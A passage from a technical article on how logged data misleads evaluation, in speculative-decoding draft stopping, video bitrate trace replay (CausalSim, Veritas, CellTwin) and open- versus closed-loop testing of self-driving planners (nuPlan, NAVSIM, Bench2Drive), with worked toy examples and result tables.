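Many systems work this way. According to the overview in *DLoop* (2026), the methods BiLD, SVIP and AdaEDL stop drafting once the draft model's confidence or entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, crosses a threshold. Others use a small trained predictor to determine after each token whether to stop.

Better stopping could make generation much faster. Huang, Guo and Wang (2024) calculated in *SpecDec++* that a perfect stopping rule would make generation 2.92 times as fast as the target model alone on a set of general instructions, compared with 1.90 times for the best fixed draft length. They used greedy decoding with a 7-billion-parameter draft model and a 70-billion-parameter target. In *PACER*, perfect draft lengths cut the number of target-model runs from 3,047 to 1,150 and made generation 1.4 times as fast as the best fixed length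 did.

SpecDec++ stops drafting when the predicted chance that at least one token so far will be rejected exceeds a threshold. Any token drafted after a rejected one is wasted, so continuing becomes less worthwhile as that chance rises. Huang and colleagues prove that stopping is better once the chance exceeds a level that depends on the two models' running times.

The predictor is trained on complete responses, which extend far beyond any cap on draft length. The target model writes each response, the draft model samples a token at every position, and the two models' probabilities give the chance that the token would be accepted. Anyone with both models can therefore compute the chance that a third token would have been accepted when a draft stopped at two. Customer retention data can't be filled in this way, because nobody can go back and observe a customer in the month after follow-up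 ended.

However, the training text mixes tokens from both models, whereas a real draft contains a run of the draft model's own tokens, and SpecDec++ warns that the predictor may become overconfident. SpecDec++ also stops every draft at 20 tokens. In the paper's tests, the method raised the speed-up from 1.90 to 2.04 on general instructions, from 2.07 to 2.26 on school mathematics, and from 2.00 to 2.23 on coding. The gain on general instructions is about a seventh of what perfect stopping would give.

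### Waiting for the missing tokens

The target model's later text can also supply the missing outcomes while the system is running. *Not-a-Bandit* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) chooses among several draft models during a response. After each round, it scores every draft model on the new text, including those that didn't produce it. But a round that ends early reveals only a little text, which limits how high the unused draft models can score. The paper calls this a censoring issue and warns that ignoring it can leave the system stuck with a worse draft model.

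For example, suppose the current draft model always gets exactly one token accepted. The target model adds one token of its own, so each round reveals two. A rival draft model would get six tokens accepted in 40% of rounds and none in the rest, for an average of 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 tokens per round. But with only two tokens revealed, it can score at most 3, and its average drops to 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. Because this is below the current model's 2, the system doesn't switch, and the next round again reveals only two tokens.

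The solution is to wait for more tokens before scoring the rival. The target model writes the same kind of text whichever draft model is helping, so six tokens are available after three rounds, and the rival then gets its correct score of 3.4. With seven specialised draft models for Llama-3.1-8B, this system averaged 7.15 tokens per round. A method from *BanditSpec* (2025), which learns only from the draft model it has just used, averaged 5.09. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of scoring every model.

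Waiting removes the censoring but not the covariance problem from the two-draft example. Liu and colleagues multiply acceptance rates along the target model's text and state that the result is unbiased. For sampled text, this is the same proxy that misranked those two draft models. The problem doesn't arise in their main experiments, which use greedy decoding.

### Replaying old text and trying longer drafts

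In *AGSPEC*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) work with coding agents, which often repeat text they have already read or written. Their system copies its drafts from this earlier text, without a draft model. To set a cap for each agent, they replay recorded sessions and count how many copied tokens would have matched what the agent wrote next, regardless of how long the drafts were in the original session. The cap is the last position where the probability of a match is at least as large as the overhead of checking one more token, measured in tokens. If that overhead is 0.1 tokens, and the eleventh and twelfth tokens match with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.09, the cap is 11.

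While running, the system also adjusts a multiplier that sets draft length below the cap. The multiplier rises after a fully accepted draft and falls after a rejection. If a draft reaches the cap and every token is accepted, the system skips the update, because "the cap censors the observation". Counting that draft as a full success would push the multiplier too high.

Skipping also biases the multiplier downward, because a draft that reaches the cap still lowers it by failing but no longer raises it by succeeding. This is like leaving out the customers who haven't left when estimating retention. The harm is probably limited, since a lower multiplier doesn't affect drafts that the cap would have shortened anyway.

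The best cap also depends on how busy the system is. On a benchmark of software repairs, raising a fixed cap from 8 to 32 tokens made one model 14% faster when it handled one request at a time. With 16 requests at once, the same change made it 30% slower, because rejected tokens take computing time from other requests. The adaptive system was 16% faster than the fixed cap of 8 with 16 requests. It couldn't test whether longer drafts would have helped on this benchmark, because every agent's cap was already at the overall limit of 24 tokens.

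Other systems produce longer drafts to see what happens. *TapOut* (2025) tries several stopping rules during use and allows drafts of up to 128 tokens, versus 6 in its fixed-length baseline. A cap this high rarely hides an outcome, although the stopping rules still end most drafts before they reach it.

*Learning to Draft* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train one policy that decides when to stop drafting and another that decides how many candidate tokens to check. The checking policy trains on drafts with random depths from 1 to 12; the standard depth is 8. The stopping policy gets a bonus for varied choices, and its training gives nearly full weight to later rewards so that it doesn't learn to stop too early. Because the policies try longer drafts during training, they learn from observed results instead of guesses about what happens past the standard depth.

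The reward is tokens per second, which accounts for both the extra time longer drafts take and the extra tokens they yield. Rewarding the checking policy for accepted length instead slightly increased the number of tokens a 13-billion-parameter model accepted per round, from 6.84 to 6.89, but reduced its speed-up from 4.13 to 3.59. The policy had learned to send too many candidates for checking, and the extra time outweighed the small gain in accepted tokens.

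## Video streaming: a replay that predicted the opposite of the live result

The logs in the last section stopped before the outcome was complete. A video player's log can be misleading even when it contains every outcome, because the network speeds in it depend partly on what the player requested.

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several quality levels. The player downloads the chunks in order and keeps those it hasn't shown yet in a buffer. If the buffer runs empty, the picture freezes, or stalls. Before each download, a bitrate algorithm (the policy) chooses the chunk's quality (the action). Higher-quality chunks are larger and take longer to download, so the algorithm has to balance picture quality against the risk of stalling.

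Let $b_t$ be the seconds of video in the buffer when the player requests chunk $t$, $s$ the size of the chunk in megabits, $c$ the download speed in megabits per second, and $T$ the playing time of a chunk (not the horizon, as it was in the investing game). Then

$$b_{t+1}=\max\!\left(0,\;b_t-\frac{s}{c}\right)+T.$$

The download takes $s/c$ seconds, during which the viewer watches video from the buffer. If the buffer holds less than $s/c$ seconds of video, playback stalls for the difference. The finished chunk then adds $T$ seconds to the buffer.

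Engineers usually score a new algorithm by trace replay, which means taking the speeds $c$ from recorded sessions, letting the new algorithm choose the qualities, and applying this equation chunk by chunk. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Mao, Chen and colleagues, describes a policy trained in such a simulator on more than 100,000 production sessions before it went live. The method is still standard. *ReForge* (2026), which uses a large language model to revise bitrate algorithms, draws a recorded bandwidth trace at random for every simulated session.

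Replay looks safer than the methods in the earlier sections. It follows the consequences of each choice through the buffer, and it needs no importance weights, which would be hopeless over the hundreds of chunks in a long session. But it relies on the exogenous trace assumption: that the recorded speeds would have been the same whatever the player had chosen. (Tests of driving software that replay recorded traffic make the same assumption about other drivers.)

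### Why the recorded speed depends on the chunk

Suppose a network path carries 4 megabits a second after a 1-second start-up delay for each chunk. A cautious player requests 2-megabit chunks. Each takes 1 + 2/4 = 1.5 seconds to download, so the logged speed is 2/1.5 = 1.33 megabits a second.

An engineer now replays this log to see whether the player could have used 8-megabit chunks. At 1.33 megabits a second, each chunk would take 6 seconds to download, but the real download would take 1 + 8/4 = 3 seconds. If a chunk plays for 4 seconds, the replay predicts that the buffer loses 2 seconds with every chunk, when it would actually gain 1 second. Starting from a buffer of 10 seconds, the simulated player stalls for 2 seconds on the fourth chunk and on every chunk after that. The engineer therefore rejects the higher quality, even though the real player would never stall.

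The error depends on which player made the log:

| Chunk size (megabits) | True download time (seconds) | Replay of a log with 2-megabit chunks | Replay of a log with 8-megabit chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 | 4 | 9 | 4.5 |

Replay is exactly right only for the player that produced the log. It underestimates the performance of players that request larger chunks and overestimates that of players that request smaller ones. These unequal errors can reverse a ranking, and a longer log doesn't shrink them.

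Real connections behave somewhat like this because TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, starts a transfer slowly, speeds up as data gets through, and may slow down again after a pause. In *Veritas*, Bothra, Gao and colleagues (2022) sent files of 2 kilobytes to 4 megabytes over a link fixed at 18 megabits a second. The smallest files moved at a small fraction of that speed, and the largest came close to it. For files of roughly 64 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, the measured speed varied widely with the length of the pause before the transfer.

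The same paper shows the misjudgement from the toy example on an emulated network whose true bandwidth was known. It tests what would happen if a service offered only higher video qualities. Replaying the logged speeds predicted that the median session would be stalled about 6.7% of the time. With the true bandwidth, stalling was negligible in every session.

### Why more data from the same player doesn't help

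Fitting a model that predicts download time from chunk size may not fix the problem, because players request larger chunks on faster paths. Suppose half the viewers have the 4-megabit path, the other half have a 1-megabit path with the same delay, and the player requests 8-megabit chunks on the fast path and 2-megabit chunks on the slow one. Every chunk then takes 3 seconds. A model fitted to this log would show no effect of size, so it would predict 3 seconds for a large chunk on the slow path, where the download would actually take 9.

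Bothra and colleagues produced this failure with Fugu, an algorithm that uses a neural network to predict download times from chunk sizes and recent downloads. They trained it on 50 sessions with very poor connections and 50 with good ones. On a new poor connection, it predicted the time for a small chunk well but greatly underestimated the time for a large one. This is the overlap problem again, because the player in the training data hardly ever requested large chunks on poor connections.

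### What random assignment adds

*CausalSim*, which Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues first posted in 2022, uses data from a randomised trial to correct the recorded speeds. The data came from Puffer, a Stanford research service that streams live television to viewers in the United States and randomly assigns a bitrate algorithm to each session. The dataset had over 230,000 sessions and 56 million video chunks.

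Random assignment means that every algorithm gets the same mix of good and bad connections, apart from luck. If the connections inferred from one algorithm's log look better than those inferred from another's, the inference must be wrong. The two paths above show how much this reveals. Suppose that algorithm A always requests 2-megabit chunks and algorithm B always requests 8-megabit chunks, and that an analyst doesn't know the start-up delay. For each possible delay $d$, the analyst can work out the capacity of each path as the chunk size divided by the download time minus $d$:

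| Assumed delay (seconds) | Capacities inferred from A's log | Capacities inferred from B's log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain replay) | 0.67 and 1.33 | 0.89 and 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 and 2.00 | 0.94 and 3.20 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 and 4.00 | 1.00 and 4.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.11 and 6.67 | 1.03 and 4.44 |

The two groups of viewers look alike only under the true delay. Once the analyst knows that delay, they can predict the download time of any chunk on either path, even though no session ran under both algorithms and nobody measured the capacity.

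CausalSim applies this idea without assuming a formula for the network. One neural network infers a hidden condition from the recorded speed and the chosen quality, and another uses that condition to predict the speed at any quality. During training, a third neural network predicts from the hidden condition which algorithm was running. If its predictions are better than chance, the hidden condition still contains information about the algorithm's choices, and training adjusts the first neural network to remove it.

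This works only if the data has some structure. The downloads can be arranged in a table with a row for each recorded download and a column for each quality. Each row has one known entry, for the quality the player requested, and the simulator has to fill in the others. *CausalSim* assumes that the table has low rank, meaning that a few numbers for each row and a few for each column determine all the entries. The toy path satisfies this because its download time is the delay plus the product of the chunk size and one number that describes the path. The algorithms in the trial must also differ enough. If A and B both always requested 2-megabit chunks, their logs would match under every assumed delay in the table above.

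### The tests on Puffer

Alomar and colleagues first tested the method by leaving out one algorithm at a time. They built the simulator from only the other algorithms' sessions, simulated the missing algorithm on those sessions, and compared the predictions with its actual performance. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because it gave each algorithm's viewers the same mix of connections.

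The comparison covered three simulators: plain replay, a neural network fitted to the logs without any causal correction, and CausalSim. On average, CausalSim's errors were 53% smaller than those of replay and 61% smaller than those of the fitted network. The fitted network therefore did worse than replay, although it had the same data as CausalSim. This test can check only totals and distributions, because nobody can rerun a real session with a different algorithm.

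A harder test is to act on a prediction when the simulators disagree. The researchers used CausalSim to tune BOLA1, a version of an algorithm called BOLA, and compared it with BBA. Both rely mainly on the buffer. BBA requests low quality when the buffer is low and raises the quality as it fills. BOLA gives each available version of the next chunk a score and picks the highest. With $v$ for the picture quality of a version, $s$ for its size and $b$ for the seconds in the buffer, the score is

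$$\frac{V\,(v+g)-b}{s},$$

where $V$ and $g$ are settings. Suppose $V(v+g)$ is 6 for a 2-megabit version and 12 for an 8-megabit one. With 2 seconds in the buffer, the scores are 2 and 1.25, so BOLA picks the small version. With 5 seconds, they are 0.5 and 0.875, so it picks the large one. The switch comes at 4 seconds, and tuning $V$ and $g$ moves it.

BOLA1 performed poorly on Puffer. In a trial that split 685,022 streams among five algorithms over three and a half months, it had better picture quality than BBA but stalled more. Marx, Yan and Winstein (2020) explain in *Implementing BOLA-BASIC on Puffer* that BOLA1's measure of picture quality exaggerated the differences between the best versions. This put many of its switching points above 15 seconds, the most that Puffer's buffer holds, so BOLA1 could never use them.

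Plain replay predicted that the tuned BOLA1 would stall 1.34 times as much as BBA, but when the researchers deployed it on Puffer, it stalled 0.7 times as much as BBA. Anyone who used replay to pick the algorithm that stalled less would have wrongly picked BBA.

This is one deployment of one algorithm, so it can't show how often replay gets the order wrong. But it is better evidence than the left-out-algorithm test because the prediction came before the result. The toy path would also produce an error in this direction if the tuned BOLA1 requested larger chunks than the algorithms whose sessions the simulator replayed.

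### Doing without a randomised trial

Most services have far more ordinary logs than randomised ones. Veritas, a method from Bothra and colleagues, avoids the need for a randomised trial by using knowledge of TCP. It requires the log to include the state of the connection at the start of each download, such as how much data TCP was willing to send at once. It then uses a model of TCP to find which bandwidths could have produced the observed download time, much as knowing the 1-second delay would give the capacity of the toy path directly. Several bandwidths may fit, so Veritas returns a range of outcomes. In the test with higher qualities, it correctly predicted negligible stalling. Its predictions depend on the model of TCP being right.

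Three of CausalSim's creators later worked out more generally when such corrections are possible. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, rely on the fact that for a given chunk, more capacity always means a higher speed. The recorded speed and the chosen quality therefore determine the hidden capacity, once the relationship between the three is known. They prove that several kinds of log are enough to learn that relationship, and tested each kind in a simulator, where the true answer for every individual download is available:

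| Method | Data needed | Squared error, relative to plain replay | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | Some chunks with randomly chosen quality | 4.1% | 28 |
| CausalSim | Randomised trial of algorithms | 9.3% | 1,091 |
| New method | Randomised trial of algorithms | 10.0% | 127 |
| New method | Log of one buffer-based algorithm | 10.4% | 37 |
| New method | Randomised trial of two buffer-based algorithms | 6.4% | 49 |

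The method in the fourth row matters most in practice because it needs no trial. An algorithm like BBA chooses quality using only the buffer level, which the log records. Among downloads that started with the same buffer level, the choice of quality is therefore independent of network conditions. The result was less dependable than the average suggests, since the error had a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points between training runs, compared with 1.0 for CausalSim. The simulator also followed the theory's assumptions, so these figures don't show how well the method would work on a real network.

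*Mowgli* (2024) handles hidden conditions differently. It learns to control the sending rate in video calls from an existing algorithm's logs, and it imitates that algorithm where the logs contain little data. This avoids having to predict the results of unfamiliar choices, but it also leaves unknown whether those choices would be better.

### When the network reacts to the player

All these corrections assume that the player's requests can change the measured speed but not the hidden condition, such as whether the network path is slow. This assumption can be false on a mobile network. A 5G base station keeps a queue of data for each phone and continually divides its capacity among the phones, partly according to how much data is waiting for each.

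Wan, Xie and Jamieson (2026), in *CellTwin*, ran a video player on a live 5G network alongside a large, continuous download. They also tested it in CellReplay, an emulator that replays recorded capacity. CellReplay records capacity by sending as much data as the connection can carry. This traffic competed equally with the download, and the base station gave each about half the capacity. In the replay, the video player could use that half, and it settled on 4K video at 15 megabits a second.

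On the live network, the player paused between chunks, so its queue was mostly empty and the base station gave most of the capacity to the other download. The player measured low speeds and chose a much lower quality, which kept its queue short and its share small. Replay was too optimistic here, the opposite of the toy example with 2-megabit chunks. Measuring the true capacity had not prevented the error, because the capacity available to the player depended partly on its own behaviour.

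Wan and colleagues didn't test CausalSim or Veritas, but their result is a problem for both. Both methods assume that a network path has a hidden capacity that stays the same across players, which is false if the base station gives a more demanding player a larger share. Random assignment would still allow a fair comparison of the algorithms in the trial, but it would no longer let an analyst apply the network conditions inferred from one player to another.

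Their solution is to learn a model of the base station that responds to the simulated player. They trained neural networks on 237 two-minute sessions from a live network, with random numbers of phones and kinds of traffic. This cut the emulation error for video quality from 7% to below 1%. They trained and tested on one operator's network, so an engineer would need new measurements before trusting the emulator elsewhere. A later section covers the risks of learned simulators like this one.

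### When plain replay is good enough

Replay is sound if the recorded speed hardly depends on the player's choices. If the start-up delay on the toy path is cut from 1 second to 0.05, the speed logged for 2-megabit chunks rises from 1.33 to 3.64 megabits a second. Replay then predicts 2.2 seconds for an 8-megabit chunk that would take 2.05, an error of 7%. Replay is also nearly sound for large chunks on a connection that starts fast. The same is true for traces of link capacity that engineers measured separately from any player, provided that the simulator adds the start-up delay itself and the network doesn't divide its capacity according to demand.

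Replay can also rank candidates correctly despite a large error if they all request chunks of similar sizes, because their download times are then wrong by similar amounts. Replay is least reliable for a candidate that behaves very differently from the player in the log, which is often the candidate an engineer most wants to know about.

A second assumption is that viewers would stop watching at the same time under any algorithm. In the simulator that Mao, Chen and colleagues describe, a session ends when the recorded viewer stopped watching. A viewer who left because of stalls might have stayed longer with a better algorithm, and replay leaves out those extra minutes.

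Even so, replay has helped to produce some of Puffer's best algorithms. *Plume* (2023) trained its controllers by replaying speeds logged on Puffer, then ran them there for a year from October 2022 against BBA, Fugu and the version of BOLA tuned with CausalSim. Two of the *Plume* controllers, Maguro and Unagi, were still the best performers on Puffer in 2025, according to *Into the Wild* (Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues, 2025). The live test was necessary because success in replay alone would have been weak evidence. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues), which reported the original Puffer trial with 63,508 users, found that sophisticated algorithms struggled to beat simple buffer-based control despite good results in simulators and emulators.

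But a live ranking also depends on where the trial takes place. Hoffman and colleagues streamed video from servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai to 11,156 paid participants, again with random assignment. In this trial, Maguro and Unagi, which beat Fugu on Puffer, had stall ratios more than three and a half times Fugu's. BBA, which came last on Puffer, stalled about as little as Fugu and less than Maguro and Unagi, though with lower picture quality.

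Part of the explanation may be that viewers with bad connections stop using Puffer. Fugu's stall ratio there fell by about half between February 2019 and February 2025 without any retraining. Hoffman and colleagues attribute the drop to viewers with good connections returning more often. Faster home internet could also have contributed. Paid participants have no such reason to leave, but they watched for an average of only 2 minutes and 45 seconds, so the start of a session affects their results far more than it affects results on a television service.

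The reversal can't be attributed to replay alone, because Maguro and Unagi differ from Fugu in design as well as in training, and all three were trained on data from Puffer's viewers. CausalSim uses random assignment on Puffer to make the inferred network conditions match across algorithms, but those conditions still come only from Puffer's viewers. A simulator built from them could predict the next Puffer trial correctly and still rank BBA and Maguro in the wrong order for São Paulo.

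## Driving planners: close to the human driver, worse on the road

A self-driving planner takes in camera images or a map of nearby traffic and outputs the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Engineers test planners in open loop or closed loop. In an open-loop test, the planner is given recorded moments from a human driver's trip, and engineers measure how far its planned path lies from the one the human took. The planner never moves the car, so the next recorded moment is the same whatever it planned. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a car in a simulator, so its plans affect the situations it faces next.

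The open-loop test scores the planner on rollouts recorded from a human driver, who is the behaviour policy. The test is quick and exactly repeatable. But a competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain hardly any moments when the car has to recover from a mistake.

### A planner that drifts and one that corrects itself

Let $x(t)$ be the car's distance in metres from the human's path after $t$ steps. Planner A adds an error of 0.1 m at every step, always in the same direction, and never corrects it. Planner B adds 0.3 m at every step but also removes half of the distance it has already drifted:

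$$\text{A: }\;x(t+1)=x(t)+0.1,\qquad \text{B: }\;x(t+1)=0.5\,x(t)+0.3.$$

| Steps driven | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's distance from the human's path (m) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| B's distance from the human's path (m) | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

After 50 steps, A is more than a lane's width from the human's path, while B has settled at 0.6 m from it. An open-loop test still ranks A first, because it puts the car back on that path before every step and so measures an error of 0.1 m for A and 0.3 m for B, however long the recording is.

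In general, a planner that follows $x(t+1)=k\,x(t)+b$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, settles at $b/(1-k)$. Every recorded moment has $x=0$, so the test measures $b$ but not $k$. Importance weights can't help because they need overlap in the situations, and no recorded moment has the car off the path.

Starting the test far enough from the human's path would reveal $k$. From 1 m out, on the side towards which both planners drift, A moves to 1.1 m and B to 0.8 m, so B looks better. From 0.2 m out on the same side, A moves to 0.3 m and B to 0.4 m, so A still looks better.

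A trained planner can do worse than A. If it has learned only from human driving, a small error takes it into situations unlike its training data, where it makes larger errors that take it even further from that data. Researchers call this compounding error.

### The 2023 nuPlan results

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found a reversal like this among real planners. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Its open-loop score depends on errors in position and heading up to 8 seconds ahead. Its closed-loop score combines progress, comfort, speed and safety margins over 15 seconds of driving, and usually falls to zero if the planner causes a collision or leaves the road. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

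| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with a learned addition | 84 | 92 |
| Human's recorded path | – | 100 | 80 |

The two scores rank the first six planners in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.77. IDM is a rule more than twenty years old that follows the centre of the lane and keeps its distance from the car in front. In one scenario illustrated in the paper, it got a low open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human, but it stayed on the road throughout. PDM-Open, which had the best open-loop score of all, is a small network that receives only the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion,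 so it has no information about other vehicles.

In two further results, the open-loop score rose while the driving got worse or stayed the same. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 and its closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54. PDM-Hybrid uses PDM-Closed's path for the first two seconds and adds a network's corrections after that. The corrections doubled the open-loop score but did not affect how the car drove, because the simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds.

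The closed-loop figures in the table come from simulations in which other vehicles react to the car. When those vehicles instead repeated their recorded movements, the same assumption as in plain replay for video streaming, no planner's score changed by more than 4 points. PDM-Closed has an advantage in both versions because it simulates 15 candidate paths and picks one using a function much like nuPlan's own score. IDM doesn't have this advantage, but it still beat every learned planner.

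Learned planners have improved since 2023. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) used PDM-Closed's function to choose among a learned planner's proposals and scored 91 on the same scenarios. The nuPlan results are better evidence about the open-loop score than about whether rule-based planners drive better than learned ones.

### Scoring safety instead of distance

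*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced an open-loop benchmark that doesn't measure distance from the human's path. The planner receives one real moment and commits to a plan for 4 seconds. The benchmark then simulates the car following this plan among vehicles that repeat their recorded movements, and calculates

$$\text{score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

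NC is 0 if the planner causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is 0 if the car leaves the road. EP is the car's progress as a share of the progress that was safely possible, TTC is 1 if the car always keeps a safe time to collision, and C measures comfort. A safe, comfortable plan that makes 60% of the possible progress scores (3 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.83, while a fast plan that causes a collision scores 0.

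NAVSIM also leaves out easy moments. In nuScenes, an older dataset, about three quarters of the scenes are simple straight driving, and a network given only the car's own motion could match the best planners. After easy moments were filtered out of NAVSIM's data, a car that just keeps its speed and direction scored 22 out of 100, down from 79.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) compared published open-loop results with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

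Distance from the human's path barely predicted this score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, where −1 would be perfect because lower error is better, but the figures it lists give −0.14. UniAD had the lowest path error, 0.73 m, but the second-lowest driving score. The weak negative correlation depends on TCP, which came last on both measures. Without TCP, the correlation is +0.37, meaning that planners with larger errors tended to score higher on driving.

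The NAVSIM score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for eight planners:

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |

SafeDrive falls from third to fifth, which Wang and colleagues attribute to caution. It had the best NAVSIM results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision, but a cautious planner that has to finish a route can lose points for driving too slowly or running out of time.

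This explanation doesn't fit the data well. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two planners that overtook it in the ranking. The version of the driving score in the table also counts slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. Caution could still have left SafeDrive stuck in traffic with its routes unfinished, but the study includes no analysis of its runs. SafeDrive beat both planners on every part of the NAVSIM score except comfort, where all eight planners were almost perfect, so reweighting the other parts couldn't correct the order.

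The correlation of 0.90 is also less reliable than it looks. It falls to 0.60 without the three planners with the lowest NAVSIM scores, which matters because developers usually choose among planners of similar quality. Repeated Bench2Drive runs of one planner can differ by about 5 points, and SafeDrive is only 7 points behind Hydra-NeXt. The results also come from different papers, so a planner may have had a different image network or different training data on each benchmark.

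Bench2Drive is also a proxy, a simulation with penalties that its designers chose. Hydra-NeXt scores 73.9 under the rules used for the table and 65.9 under rules that penalise slow driving. Scores also depend heavily on the software between the planner and the simulated car. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, added a layer that adjusts a planner's paths and controls braking. This raised the driving score from 42.3 to 55.9 without changing the planner, a larger gain than SafeDrive would need to overtake VADv2. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, warn that unless papers report such details, a comparison of planners may actually be a comparison of the software around them.

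### The case for better open-loop tests

A closed-loop test can take hours per planner and give a different result each time. NAVSIM gives a planner the same score on every run, and three separately trained copies of one planner all scored between 83.3 and 84.4. Its creators also had much more evidence of correlation than eight published results, because they ran 151 planners through both NAVSIM and nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. The two scores were positively correlated for each of the five types of planner.

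Some of this agreement arises because the two scores have similar formulas: *NAVSIM* adapted its score from nuPlan's closed-loop score. The correlation was also weaker for 15-second closed-loop runs than for 4-second ones, as expected if errors compound.

NAVSIM's second version tests recovery as well. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe how it works:

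1. The planner makes a 4-second plan from a real recorded moment, as before.
2. It then makes new plans from computer-generated camera views, which show the scene 4 seconds later from positions up to 2 m to either side of the human's, and from further ahead or behind.
3. The benchmark averages the scores of these new plans, giving most weight to the positions closest to where the first plan ended, and multiplies the average by the first plan's score.

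The second step measures something like $k$ in the drift example. The views don't depend on the planner, so the same set can be used for every candidate. A scenario requires about 13 plans, compared with 80 in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. Across 83 planners, the correlation with closed-loop scores was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single plan. These planners received the true positions of everything around them, so the correlation doesn't reflect mistakes in interpreting camera images. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the score predicts driving on real roads.

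With more varied scenes, even distance from the human's path can be informative, but only about large differences between planners. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a network called AD-MLP came last in both the open-loop and the closed-loop test. Among the top planners, VAD had the lowest path error, but UniAD drove best in the closed-loop test.

Critics reply that making a few separate plans is still not the same as driving. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating open-loop scores only as auxiliary indicators, and *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out that NAVSIM tests planners on drift prepared in advance instead of letting them keep replanning as they drive. How much this difference matters depends on whether planners fail in situations that only their own driving would create.

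### Turning at junctions in reconstructed streets

New simulators make it possible to test this with realistic camera images. They build a three-dimensional model of a real street from recordings, then generate the view from wherever the planner has driven. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, took 269 turns at junctions from three such simulators, AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM. They tested six released planners and one of their own. The table includes the released planners that have a score from NAVSIM's second version:

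| Planner | NAVSIM score | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| Gao and colleagues' planner | 88.7 | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Human's recorded drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

On the turns in NAVSIM's own data, the four released planners produced successful plans 86–95% of the time. When they had to drive through turns, they passed 9–68% of the time, even though the passing rule was more lenient. Other traffic was rarely the cause, as only about a tenth of their failures were collisions with other vehicles that were the planner's fault.

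The NAVSIM scores in the table use the second version's formula on ordinary recorded moments, without the generated views. On the official two-stage test, which also uses harder scenes, DrivoR scores 54.5 instead of 90.1. The turning failures are therefore evidence against scoring plans only from the human driver's positions, but they don't show how well the two-stage test would have predicted them.

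Gao and colleagues found that inside the junctions, garage's plans strayed from a 1 m corridor around the human's path in 2–3% of moments when they started from the human's recorded positions, and in 12% when they started from positions garage had reached by itself. On straight roads, most planners steered back after drifting.

For three planners, the researchers then chose turns that the planner normally passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. With the rotation in the harmful direction, the planners failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused only one failure in 176 runs. In failed turns, the researchers rotated each plan to cancel the car's current heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. This prevented failure in 36 of 71 turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction prevented it in 3. Like planner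 A, these planners corrected too little, which had not been visible in plans made from the human's positions.

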